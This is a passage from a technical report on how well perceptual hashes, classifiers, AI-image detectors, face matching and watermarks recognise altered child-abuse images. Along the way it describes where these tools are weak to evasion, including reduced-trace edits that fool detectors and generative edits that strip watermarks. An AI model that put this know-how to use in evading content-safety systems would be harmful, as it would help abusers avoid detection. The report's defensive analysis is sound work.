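### Encrypted codes and secret keys

Singhi and colleagues also propose encrypting the stored codes to hide them from attackers, but anyone who has a listed picture can still compute its code with the public software. Searching encrypted codes is also slow. Their prototype took more than 100 seconds on an ordinary processor to check one picture against 1,000 entries. At that rate, checking five million entries would take about six days.

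Adding a secret key takes much less computation. Kazempourradi and colleagues used one to choose the random planes that reduce a DINOv2 vector to a 256-bit code. Without the right key, their reconstruction network could recover only an average-looking picture from a code, so the key protects privacy. It gave little protection against evasion, because it affects only the last step. Changes designed to fool several ordinary image networks, including DINOv2, also defeated the keyed version. Every company that computes codes for a shared list would also need the key, so one leak would expose them all.

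### CertPHash: limits on every possible attack

Tests can show that particular attacks fail, but not that a better attack would fail too. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a limit on how much any attack of a given size could change a code. It trains a new network to imitate the codes of PDQ, PhotoDNA or NeuralHash.

The calculation starts with a range for each pixel, such as its original value plus or minus 8 grey levels out of 255, and carries these ranges through the network. For example, if a value between 1 and 2 enters a step that doubles it, the result is between 2 and 4. The final step gives a range for every number in the code. If the code farthest from the original within those ranges still matches it, no pixel changes within the starting ranges can evade the system.

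The ranges can easily become too wide to prove anything. For example, subtracting a number between 0 and 1 from itself always gives 0, but a calculation that treats the two copies as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up over many layers. Yang and colleagues therefore train the network to keep the calculated ranges narrow, and use a separate penalty to keep the worst-case codes of different pictures apart.

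For changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, CertPHash guaranteed that 100% of test pictures could not evade matching and that 95% could not collide with another test picture. Ordinary adversarial training gave these guarantees for only 0.01% and 0% of pictures. CertPHash was also tested on separating altered copies from other pictures, using a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Across 16 kinds of ordinary alteration, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.93 for PhotoDNA, 0.92 for PDQ and 0.84 for NeuralHash.

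These results are for images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, which may have put hashes designed for full-size photographs at a disadvantage. The guarantee also depends on the threshold, because a looser one makes evasion easier to rule out. For PDQ codes, the team accepted up to 90 differing bits as a match, while the usual limit is 31.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues developed RD-PHash partly in response to CertPHash's limitations. Their presentation, *RDPHash Slides*, reports better resistance to attacks and ordinary alterations, but leaves formal guarantees for future work.

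### DualShield: a guarantee for existing hashes

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps the existing fingerprint and changes how the system compares pictures, whereas CertPHash requires a new network. DualShield uses randomized smoothing, in which the system adds random noise to both pictures many times, compares each noisy pair, and uses the majority result.

An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy uploads. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and most votes stay the same. Let p be the probability that a noisy pair matches, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and d the size of the change. After the change, the probability of a match is at least

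Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. This stays above one half, so the majority still votes for a match, as long as d is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. The size d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. DualShield uses a σ of 0.10, so R is 0.10 if 84% of noisy pairs match and 0.30 if 99.86% match. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit.

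DualShield's other part, hardening, slightly alters a picture before someone publishes it so that its copies will match more reliably under noise, without making it match unrelated pictures. The altered picture becomes both the public version and the reference.

The table shows the averages for eight learned fingerprints.

| Defence | Evasion with full knowledge | Evasion with queries only | Certified radius |
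|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | – |
| Smoothing | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

Most of the remaining successful attacks came when the attacker could visibly damage the picture. Attackers with full knowledge succeeded 0.09% of the time under the tightest of three limits on how much they could change the picture, and 30.8% of the time under the loosest.

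Evasion rates alone can mislead. With the defence added, the CertPHash version of PDQ, one of the eight fingerprints, resisted every attack, but it also matched every pair of unrelated pictures, with or without the defence. It scored well in the original CertPHash tests, but that score measures only whether copies are closer than other pictures, and all of them can fall inside the threshold. Excluding this fingerprint raises the defended evasion rates only slightly, to 13.5% and 1.5%.

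The certified radius is also a poor way to tell which fingerprint is strongest, because seven of the eight averaged 0.2993, the most the procedure can certify. Even if all 5,000 noisy pairs it tests match, the procedure can only establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.86%. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about seven billion comparisons. Stronger noise would also raise the limit, but it would make true copies harder to recognise.

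### How large is a radius of 0.3?

The DualShield tests used 512 by 512 pixel colour pictures, each with 786,432 brightness values. The table gives the approximate size of some changes to such a picture, measured on the same scale as the radius.

| Change | Size |
|---|---|
| Limit of the guarantee | 0.3 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1.7 |
| Light recompression, with a typical error of 1% of the brightness range | 9 |
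| Repainting 1% of the picture, with a typical shift of 20% in that area | 18 |
| Re-rendering the whole picture, with a typical shift of 10% | 89 |

An image changed beyond the limit may still match, and most fingerprints easily tolerate recompression, but the proof does not cover such changes. The guarantee does not cover changing even a single pixel from black to white, let alone a generative edit. CertPHash's guarantee allows more change to each pixel, but repainting an object will usually exceed that limit too.

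Sun and colleagues did not use a generative model to edit any of their test pictures, though a third of the pictures came from a diffusion model, so the attack results don't show whether fingerprints survive generative edits. On ordinary alterations, DualShield raised SSCD's miss rate from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation, even though this test used only the mildest version of each change. An operator who mostly sees cropped copies would lose more from these extra misses than they gained from resistance to rare attacks.

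### Could a hash list use DualShield?

Hardening can't help with abuse images already in circulation, because nobody can replace the copies that people have. For those images, the relevant row of the results table is smoothing alone, which cut evasion by attackers with full knowledge by more than half but barely affected attackers who could only send queries.

Hardening would suit a photographer or news agency that controls a picture's first publication, but it can visibly alter the picture. Pictures hardened for DINOHash had noticeable differences in texture and scored only 0.70 for structural similarity to their originals, where 1 means identical.

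Smoothing also has a practical problem, because DualShield adds noise to the reference picture and a platform usually has only that picture's code. Adding noise only to the upload would avoid this, and the same formula would apply, but Sun and colleagues did not test that version. Alternatively, an organisation that holds the originals could compute and distribute codes for many noisy versions of each.

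The computation required depends on whether the platform needs the guarantee. DualShield uses 100 noisy pairs to reach a decision and another 5,000 to certify it. SSCD takes 2.7 milliseconds per picture on the graphics processor used in the benchmark, so 100 noisy versions of an upload would take about a quarter of a second and all 5,100 about 14 seconds. A platform with ten million uploads a day would need about 30 such processors for the decisions alone, or about 1,600 to certify them too. Voting on noisy versions is therefore practical for a large platform, but certifying every upload is hard to justify for such a small radius.

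The test also doesn't show whether smoothing keeps false matches rare enough. Sun and colleagues checked only 2,000 unrelated pairs for each fingerprint. Even with no false matches among them, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean 5,000 false matches for each upload checked against a list of five million.

### The cost of replacing a hash

Computing new codes is cheap. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that fingerprinting a million images costs $1.29 with PDQ and $2.81 with the 2021 challenge winner, excluding the cost of decoding the files. For 12 million images, roughly the number of hashes NCMEC shares, the more expensive method would cost about $34. Twelve million SSCD vectors would take up about 25 gigabytes, which a server can store without much difficulty.

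*Media Integrity and Authentication* warns that fingerprinting has significant scaling costs, but it discusses fingerprinting as a way to verify where media came from. This use could require registering every picture a camera or AI service produces, far more than a hash list holds.

A new fingerprint also has to give the same result on different computers, because one organisation computes the listed code and another computes the code of the upload. Kazempourradi and colleagues checked this by fingerprinting the same 200 files on two kinds of machine. PDQ's codes were the same every time, and the learned vectors were almost identical. Marr–Hildreth, an older hash based on edges, gave different codes for 89% of the files. For 23 of them, the codes differed enough that the file no longer matched itself.

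The main obstacle to adopting a new hash is access to the original pictures, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Clearinghouses, hotlines and police forces could recompute the entries for pictures they have kept, but platforms that receive only hashes could not. StopNCII never receives the pictures, so it would have to ask each person to submit a new hash, and some may have deleted the picture or be unreachable.

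Platforms would therefore have to run the old and new fingerprints side by side, perhaps for years, and handle the false matches from both. Organisations can make the next change easier by computing several kinds of fingerprint when an analyst first confirms an image, while they still have the original. This only works for algorithms that already exist, so someone has to keep the abuse images to compute fingerprints with later algorithms.

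## What can recognise an altered image when its fingerprint no longer matches?

When a fingerprint misses an altered image, a platform can still examine what the picture shows, how it was made and who appears in it. Classifiers for harmful content help most, because they need no stored original and apply to every kind of generative change. None of these methods replaces a fingerprint match, though, because it links an upload to a picture that a person has already confirmed as harmful.

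The table shows what each tool could detect after the four kinds of change.

| Tool | What it detects | One region repainted | Whole picture re-rendered | Same person in a new scene | Wholly synthetic image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content classifier | Forbidden subject matter | If the harm is visible | If the harm is visible | If the harm is visible | If the harm is visible |
| AI-image detector | Traces of a generative model | Unreliable for small regions | Often | Often | Often |
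| Face matching | A particular person | If the face is intact | If the likeness survives | If the likeness is close | No |
| Watermark in the original | A mark added before sharing | Often | Sometimes | Unlikely | No |
| Mark added by the AI tool | The tool that made the picture | If the tool adds one | If the tool adds one | If the tool adds one | If the tool adds one |

### Classifiers for harmful content

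A harmful-content classifier estimates how likely a picture is to belong to a forbidden category. Developers train it on labelled examples. Safe Online's *AI CSAM Classifier* compares it to an email spam filter, which is trained in much the same way. OpenAI runs uploads through a classifier from Thorn, a US nonprofit, which trains it partly on material reported to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Google's Content Safety API uses a classifier to prioritise pictures for reviewers.

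Thorn's detection software, Safer, combines a classifier with a hash list. In 2024, it matched just under two million known files and flagged more than 2.2 million possible new ones, according to Thorn's *Today the internet is safer*. Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* gives a figure of more than 3.84 million possible new files for 2025. The possible new files are predicted, not confirmed, to be abuse images, and the rise may partly reflect more customers or more uploads.

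Error rates are much harder to find than counts. Hive, a content-moderation company, offers a classifier with Thorn. Hive's chief executive told Ars Technica that extensive testing had substantially reduced false positives and false negatives, but would not share the statistics (*Child safety org launches AI model trained on real child sex abuse*, 2024).

Under the EU's temporary rules on voluntary scanning, the social app Yubo reported an error rate of 20% in 2023 and 13% in 2024 for detecting new abuse material and grooming. Microsoft said its data were insufficient to calculate a rate. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who opposes such scanning, quotes both statements from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Yubo's figures appear to combine pictures with conversations, so they are a poor guide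 to how well a classifier judges pictures.

Breyer notes that the statistics leave out human review, and concludes that the software is even less accurate than they suggest. That seems backwards, because figures without human review already describe the software alone, and fewer errors should remain after a person has checked the flags. The rules have since lapsed (Digital Watch, *EU lapse in child safety rules raises concerns*), so the yearly company reports they required may not continue.

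A published precision figure can mislead because precision depends on how common abuse images are among the uploads, as well as on the classifier. The headline of an early news report on Safer, *New AI tool detects child sexual abuse material with ‘99% precision’*, implies that only one flag in a hundred is wrong. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of new abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand. The table shows the results for ten million uploads on two imaginary services.

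| | Ordinary social network | File host popular with offenders |
|---|---|---|
| New abuse images uploaded | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90,000 |
| Wrong flags | about 10,000 | about 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 90% |

The same software is right nine times in ten on one service and less than one time in ten on the other.

A flag is therefore weaker evidence than a match. It means only that the picture resembles the software's training examples, and an innocent photograph of a child in the bath might resemble them too. A person needs to look at the picture before anyone closes an account or reports its owner.

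Classifiers have an advantage with altered abuse images because an edit can change the composition without removing the abuse. But none of these figures covers AI-altered images separately, so they don't show how often classifiers catch the copies that fingerprints miss.

### Detectors of AI-made images

An AI-image detector estimates whether a generative model made or altered a picture. Its estimate is little help in judging whether the picture is harmful, because most AI-made pictures are harmless and most known abuse images came from cameras.

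Microsoft speculates in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that its own detectors could be right about 95% of the time if the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. But it cites precision below 70% for off-the-shelf detectors on pictures from leading generators. Pictures in which a model has repainted only one region are harder to detect.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) helps explain why. Many editors convert the whole photograph to a compressed latent and back, even when the user wants to change only one object. The conversion leaves a faint trace across the entire picture, mainly in the finest detail. Most of the detectors the team tested relied on this trace instead of recognising the generated object. When the team converted real photographs the same way without generating anything, one detector classified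 91% of them as fake.

The main test used 30,000 sets of pictures, each containing a real photograph, an ordinary AI edit of it, and a reduced-trace version with the same generated content but much less of the overall trace. Two commercial detectors were right more than 90% of the time when telling real photographs from ordinary edits, but only about 55% of the time when telling them from reduced-trace versions. Guessing would give 50%. One detector caught 83% of the ordinary edits but only 10% of the reduced-trace versions. It rarely called a real photograph fake in either test, so an operator who monitored only false alarms wouldn't notice the failure.

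People also did poorly in a study with 153 participants, where their accuracy fell from 63.8% on the ordinary edits to 56.2% on the others. Human reviewers are therefore a weak safeguard against missed edits, though they may easily see that a picture shows abuse.

Nebioglu and colleagues note that some widely used editing software already produces pictures with little of the trace, so these failures can happen without an attacker. The best detector in the main test was right 81% of the time overall, but only 56% when the edit covered up to a fifth of the picture. Fingerprints, by contrast, cope well with small edits and badly with re-rendering. The two tools could complement each other, but a detector can't identify the original picture.

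An investigator may still want to know whether AI was involved, for example to decide which pictures need closer examination. Closing a search for a victim because a detector flagged a picture as AI-made would be a mistake, since an edited photograph can show a real child. *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends detectors mainly for forensic experts who know how they fail. It also describes a paradox in which people become more likely to trust a detector's wrong results as its accuracy improves.

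### Matching faces and victims

When a model puts a known person in a new scene but preserves their likeness, comparing face embeddings (the vectors used in face recognition) can still link the result to earlier pictures of them.

Repeated edits can reduce that likeness. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) edited portraits, artworks and pictures of objects up to four times. They measured each edited picture's similarity to its original, using a face-recognition network for the portraits and other networks for the rest. On a scale where the original scores 1, the average was 0.73 after one generative edit and 0.49 after four. These averages combine all three kinds of picture, so they don't show how much the faces changed.

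Face matching also invades privacy much more than image matching does. To find known victims among its uploads, a platform would have to compute a face vector for everyone in every photograph. The list of victims' vectors would itself be sensitive, because anyone who obtained it could use it to search for those people elsewhere. Correct matches would often be harmful too, such as when the system linked a victim's later graduation photograph to the abuse.

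False matches would add to the harm. Suppose a list holds the faces of 20,000 victims and one comparison in a million between different people produces a false match. Each face checked against the list would produce 0.02 false matches on average. A platform that processes ten million faces a day would get 200,000 false matches a day, while an investigator who searches 1,000 faces from a seized computer would get about 20 in total. The investigator also has a specific reason to search and can check each result against the case files.

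Face matching is therefore much easier to justify for police and hotlines trying to identify victims than for general scanning. A person might also agree to let a service look for fakes of their face, but it would find ordinary photographs of them too, and someone would have to separate the two.

### Signed records and watermarks

A system can look for information that someone added to a picture before sharing it, rather than recognise the picture from its content. C2PA, the technical standard for recording where media came from, attaches a signed record called a manifest to the file. The manifest can show which camera or program made the picture, what edits followed and where in the frame. The signature shows whether anyone has changed the record or the picture since. But a screenshot does not include the manifest, and some social networks remove it during upload.

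An invisible watermark puts a short message, such as an identification number, into the pixels, so it can survive when the manifest is lost. The number can then point to a stored copy of the manifest.

Neither can identify an old abuse image, because nobody marked those pictures before they began to circulate, and marking one copy now would leave the others unmarked. A mark can help with new edits if the AI tool adds it to the result. It identifies the tool, and the company's records may show which account requested the picture. The EU's AI Act requires generative systems to mark their output, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to systems that were on the market before August. Someone who runs an open model privately can still produce pictures without a mark.

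### Why a watermark can vanish when the picture survives

An invisible watermark has to be faint, and diffusion editing removes faint detail. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, explain the problem with the same noise equation that shows why a picture's layout survives. If a watermark changes the d numbers in a picture's latent by amounts that together form the vector δ, its signal-to-noise ratio after the editor adds noise is

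SNR = ᾱ_t ‖δ‖² / [(1 − ᾱ_t) d]

Here ᾱ_t is again the weight on the original. If the watermark changes each number by about 0.05 and ᾱ_t is one half, the ratio is 0.0025, so the noise is 400 times as strong as the watermark. A decoder can combine weak evidence from thousands of numbers, so the noise alone doesn't always destroy the message. But the model then removes whatever looks like noise, and an invisible watermark looks a lot like noise. The picture's layout remains because it is far stronger than the watermark.

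In *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) added patterns of different fineness to 1,000 pictures and edited the pictures with generative models. The edits generally removed the medium and fine patterns but left the broad ones almost intact. JPEG compression did not have this effect, so a watermark that survives compression may still fail after a generative edit.

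Lu and colleagues also tested eleven watermarking methods on re-rendering, global edits, local edits and conversion to video. They set the detectors to wrongly flag one unmarked picture in a thousand, and most methods failed to detect their watermarks after these edits. Watermarks from two older methods sometimes survived, but they reduced picture quality. The team's own method, VINE, did better by putting more of the message into broad patterns. The team trained it with blurring instead of generative edits, because blurring removes similar detail and needs far less computing.

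Newer watermarks keep more of the message. Tang and Bharati tested four recent ones, including VINE, and after a single generative edit an average of 82% to 97% of the bits could still be read correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The two that did best on these edits fell to about 50% when the image was cropped or mirrored, while the other two handled those changes almost perfectly.

A high share of correct bits doesn't guarantee a readable message. If each bit of a 100-bit message has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole message will be correct only about once in 40,000 attempts. Error correction can help, but it leaves room for only a shorter message. A system can also test for one message it expects. An unmarked picture would match that message in about 50 of 100 bits, with a standard deviation of 5, so 90 matches would be very strong evidence that the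 picture is marked.

### How much do watermarks and fingerprints add to each other?

In their October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked product photographs from their list, altered the marked copies and tried to identify them by watermark and by fingerprint. The watermark identified 62% of the altered copies, the smaller DINOv2 fingerprint identified 61%, and at least one of the two worked for 69%.

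Together, the watermark and the DINOv2 fingerprint identified 69% of the copies. They would have identified about 85% if they had failed independently, but they often failed on the same copies, such as those with large crops or rotations. The watermark did better with noise and added text, and the fingerprint did better with padding and slight rotation. The watermark alone identified 62%, and adding PDQ instead of DINOv2 raised that by only two points.

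These were ordinary alterations, not generative edits. The 69% includes every copy that at least one method identified correctly, but a real system would have to decide what to do when the methods disagreed. The watermark reader found an apparently valid message in 2.7% of altered pictures that had no watermark, so a system must check that the message belongs to a listed picture.

Adding a watermark can also stop an image's fingerprint from matching that of the unmarked original. The image code from the ISCC standard failed to match for 62% of the watermarked photographs, SSCD for 18% and PDQ for 0.3%. A service that uses both watermarks and fingerprints should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, so that the fingerprint describes the version people will share.

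### Microsoft's view of fingerprints

*Media Integrity and Authentication* examines how reliable signed records, watermarks and perceptual hashes are, separately and together. Of the 60 possible combinations of results it lists, 20 allow high confidence about where a file came from. In all 20, a cryptographic hash shows that the file is an exact copy of the one described in the signed record. The record is either still attached to the file or retrieved from storage using a watermark.

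When neither of the other methods works, a matching perceptual hash gives only low confidence, because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its hash. Microsoft concludes that perceptual hashes are suitable for manual forensic work and for finding known harmful pictures, but not for automatically telling the public where a picture came from.

That conclusion is not an argument against using hash matching to find abuse images. Someone checking a news photograph needs to know whether anyone has altered it, while a platform searching for a known abuse image also wants to find altered copies. An altered copy fails the exact-copy test against the original's record. It could have a trustworthy record of its own only if the editing program wrote one, and offenders have strong reasons to avoid or remove such records.

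### Protecting a photograph before someone edits it

Another approach is to try to stop the edit from working. Before sharing a photograph, its owner changes the pixels slightly to interfere with AI editors. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for open editors, which people can run without a company's safeguards.

The editors in their tests build a new picture from many small patches. For each patch, the network assigns weights to patches of the source photograph, and a higher weight means that it draws more on that part. This is called attention. To redraw an eye, the editor might give nearly all the weight to the eye in the source. VETO searches for pixel changes that spread the weights out, by maximising their entropy:

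H = −Σ A log A

where A stands for each weight. With four source patches, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39. When the weights are nearly equal, the editor draws on everything at once and can't pick out the details it needs to reproduce the person. VETO measures this in both directions between the source and the new picture, and the owner doesn't need to know what instruction someone will later give.

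The team tested 300 editing tasks, some harmless and some involving defamation or violence. All the people pictured were synthetic. An edit counted as successful only if it followed the instruction and preserved the source's content or identity. With FLUX.2, an open editor from Black Forest Labs, the success rate fell from 81% to 3% as judged by an AI model, and from 89% to 4% as judged by human raters. With a second editor, the success rate judged by the AI model fell from 58% to 10%, but this required larger changes to the photograph.

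The protection also worked against several modified versions of FLUX.2, and a single set of changes to a photograph could protect it against both editors. But VETO needs access to an editor's internal workings, so these results don't show that it would work against a closed commercial service or a future model with a different design.

Ordinary sharing weakens the protection. Grebe and colleagues designed a version to withstand cropping and compression, then processed the pictures roughly as a social network might. Edits succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected photographs. Software that deliberately cleans a picture weakened the protection more. The method also can't protect copies already online, or stop a model from making a harmful picture from text alone.

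Tang and Bharati tested four other protections of this kind. After one generative edit, protected pictures scored between 0.27 and 0.47 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.73 for unprotected pictures. Tang and Bharati describe this as a loss of effectiveness, but by their own measure a lower score means the protection worked. Such tools may be worthwhile for someone who wants to share a photograph publicly, but they don't help recognise an edit that succeeds.

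### Combining the tools

A platform can start with the strongest evidence by comparing each upload with its hash lists and having a reviewer check any match. If there is no match, a learned fingerprint with a looser threshold can suggest possible originals, which also need review.

A classifier then examines the remaining uploads and sends suspicious ones to a reviewer. The platform can check for a manifest or watermark at the same time. One left by an AI tool may help investigators trace the picture, but its absence doesn't show that the picture is a camera photograph. An AI-image detector provides weaker evidence, and the platform should not use it to decide whether a picture is harmful.

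After a reviewer finds reason for concern, a hotline or police force that lawfully holds the originals can compare the upload with them directly, and face matching can help identify a victim. Leaving these more intrusive checks to investigators keeps victims' faces and the original abuse pictures away from the platform.

Each additional tool catches some copies that the others miss, but fewer than its success rate on its own suggests. Suppose fingerprints match 600 of 1,000 altered copies and a classifier would flag 80% of the 1,000. If the two fail independently, only 80 copies get past both. If the pictures that fingerprints miss are also harder for the classifier, as many as 200 could get through. Adding tools can also increase the number of wrong flags. Two tools that each wrongly flag one harmless picture in a thousand could together send up to 20,000 harmless pictures to reviewers from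 ten million uploads.

Once a reviewer confirms an altered image, its own hash can join the list, and later copies of that version will match directly.
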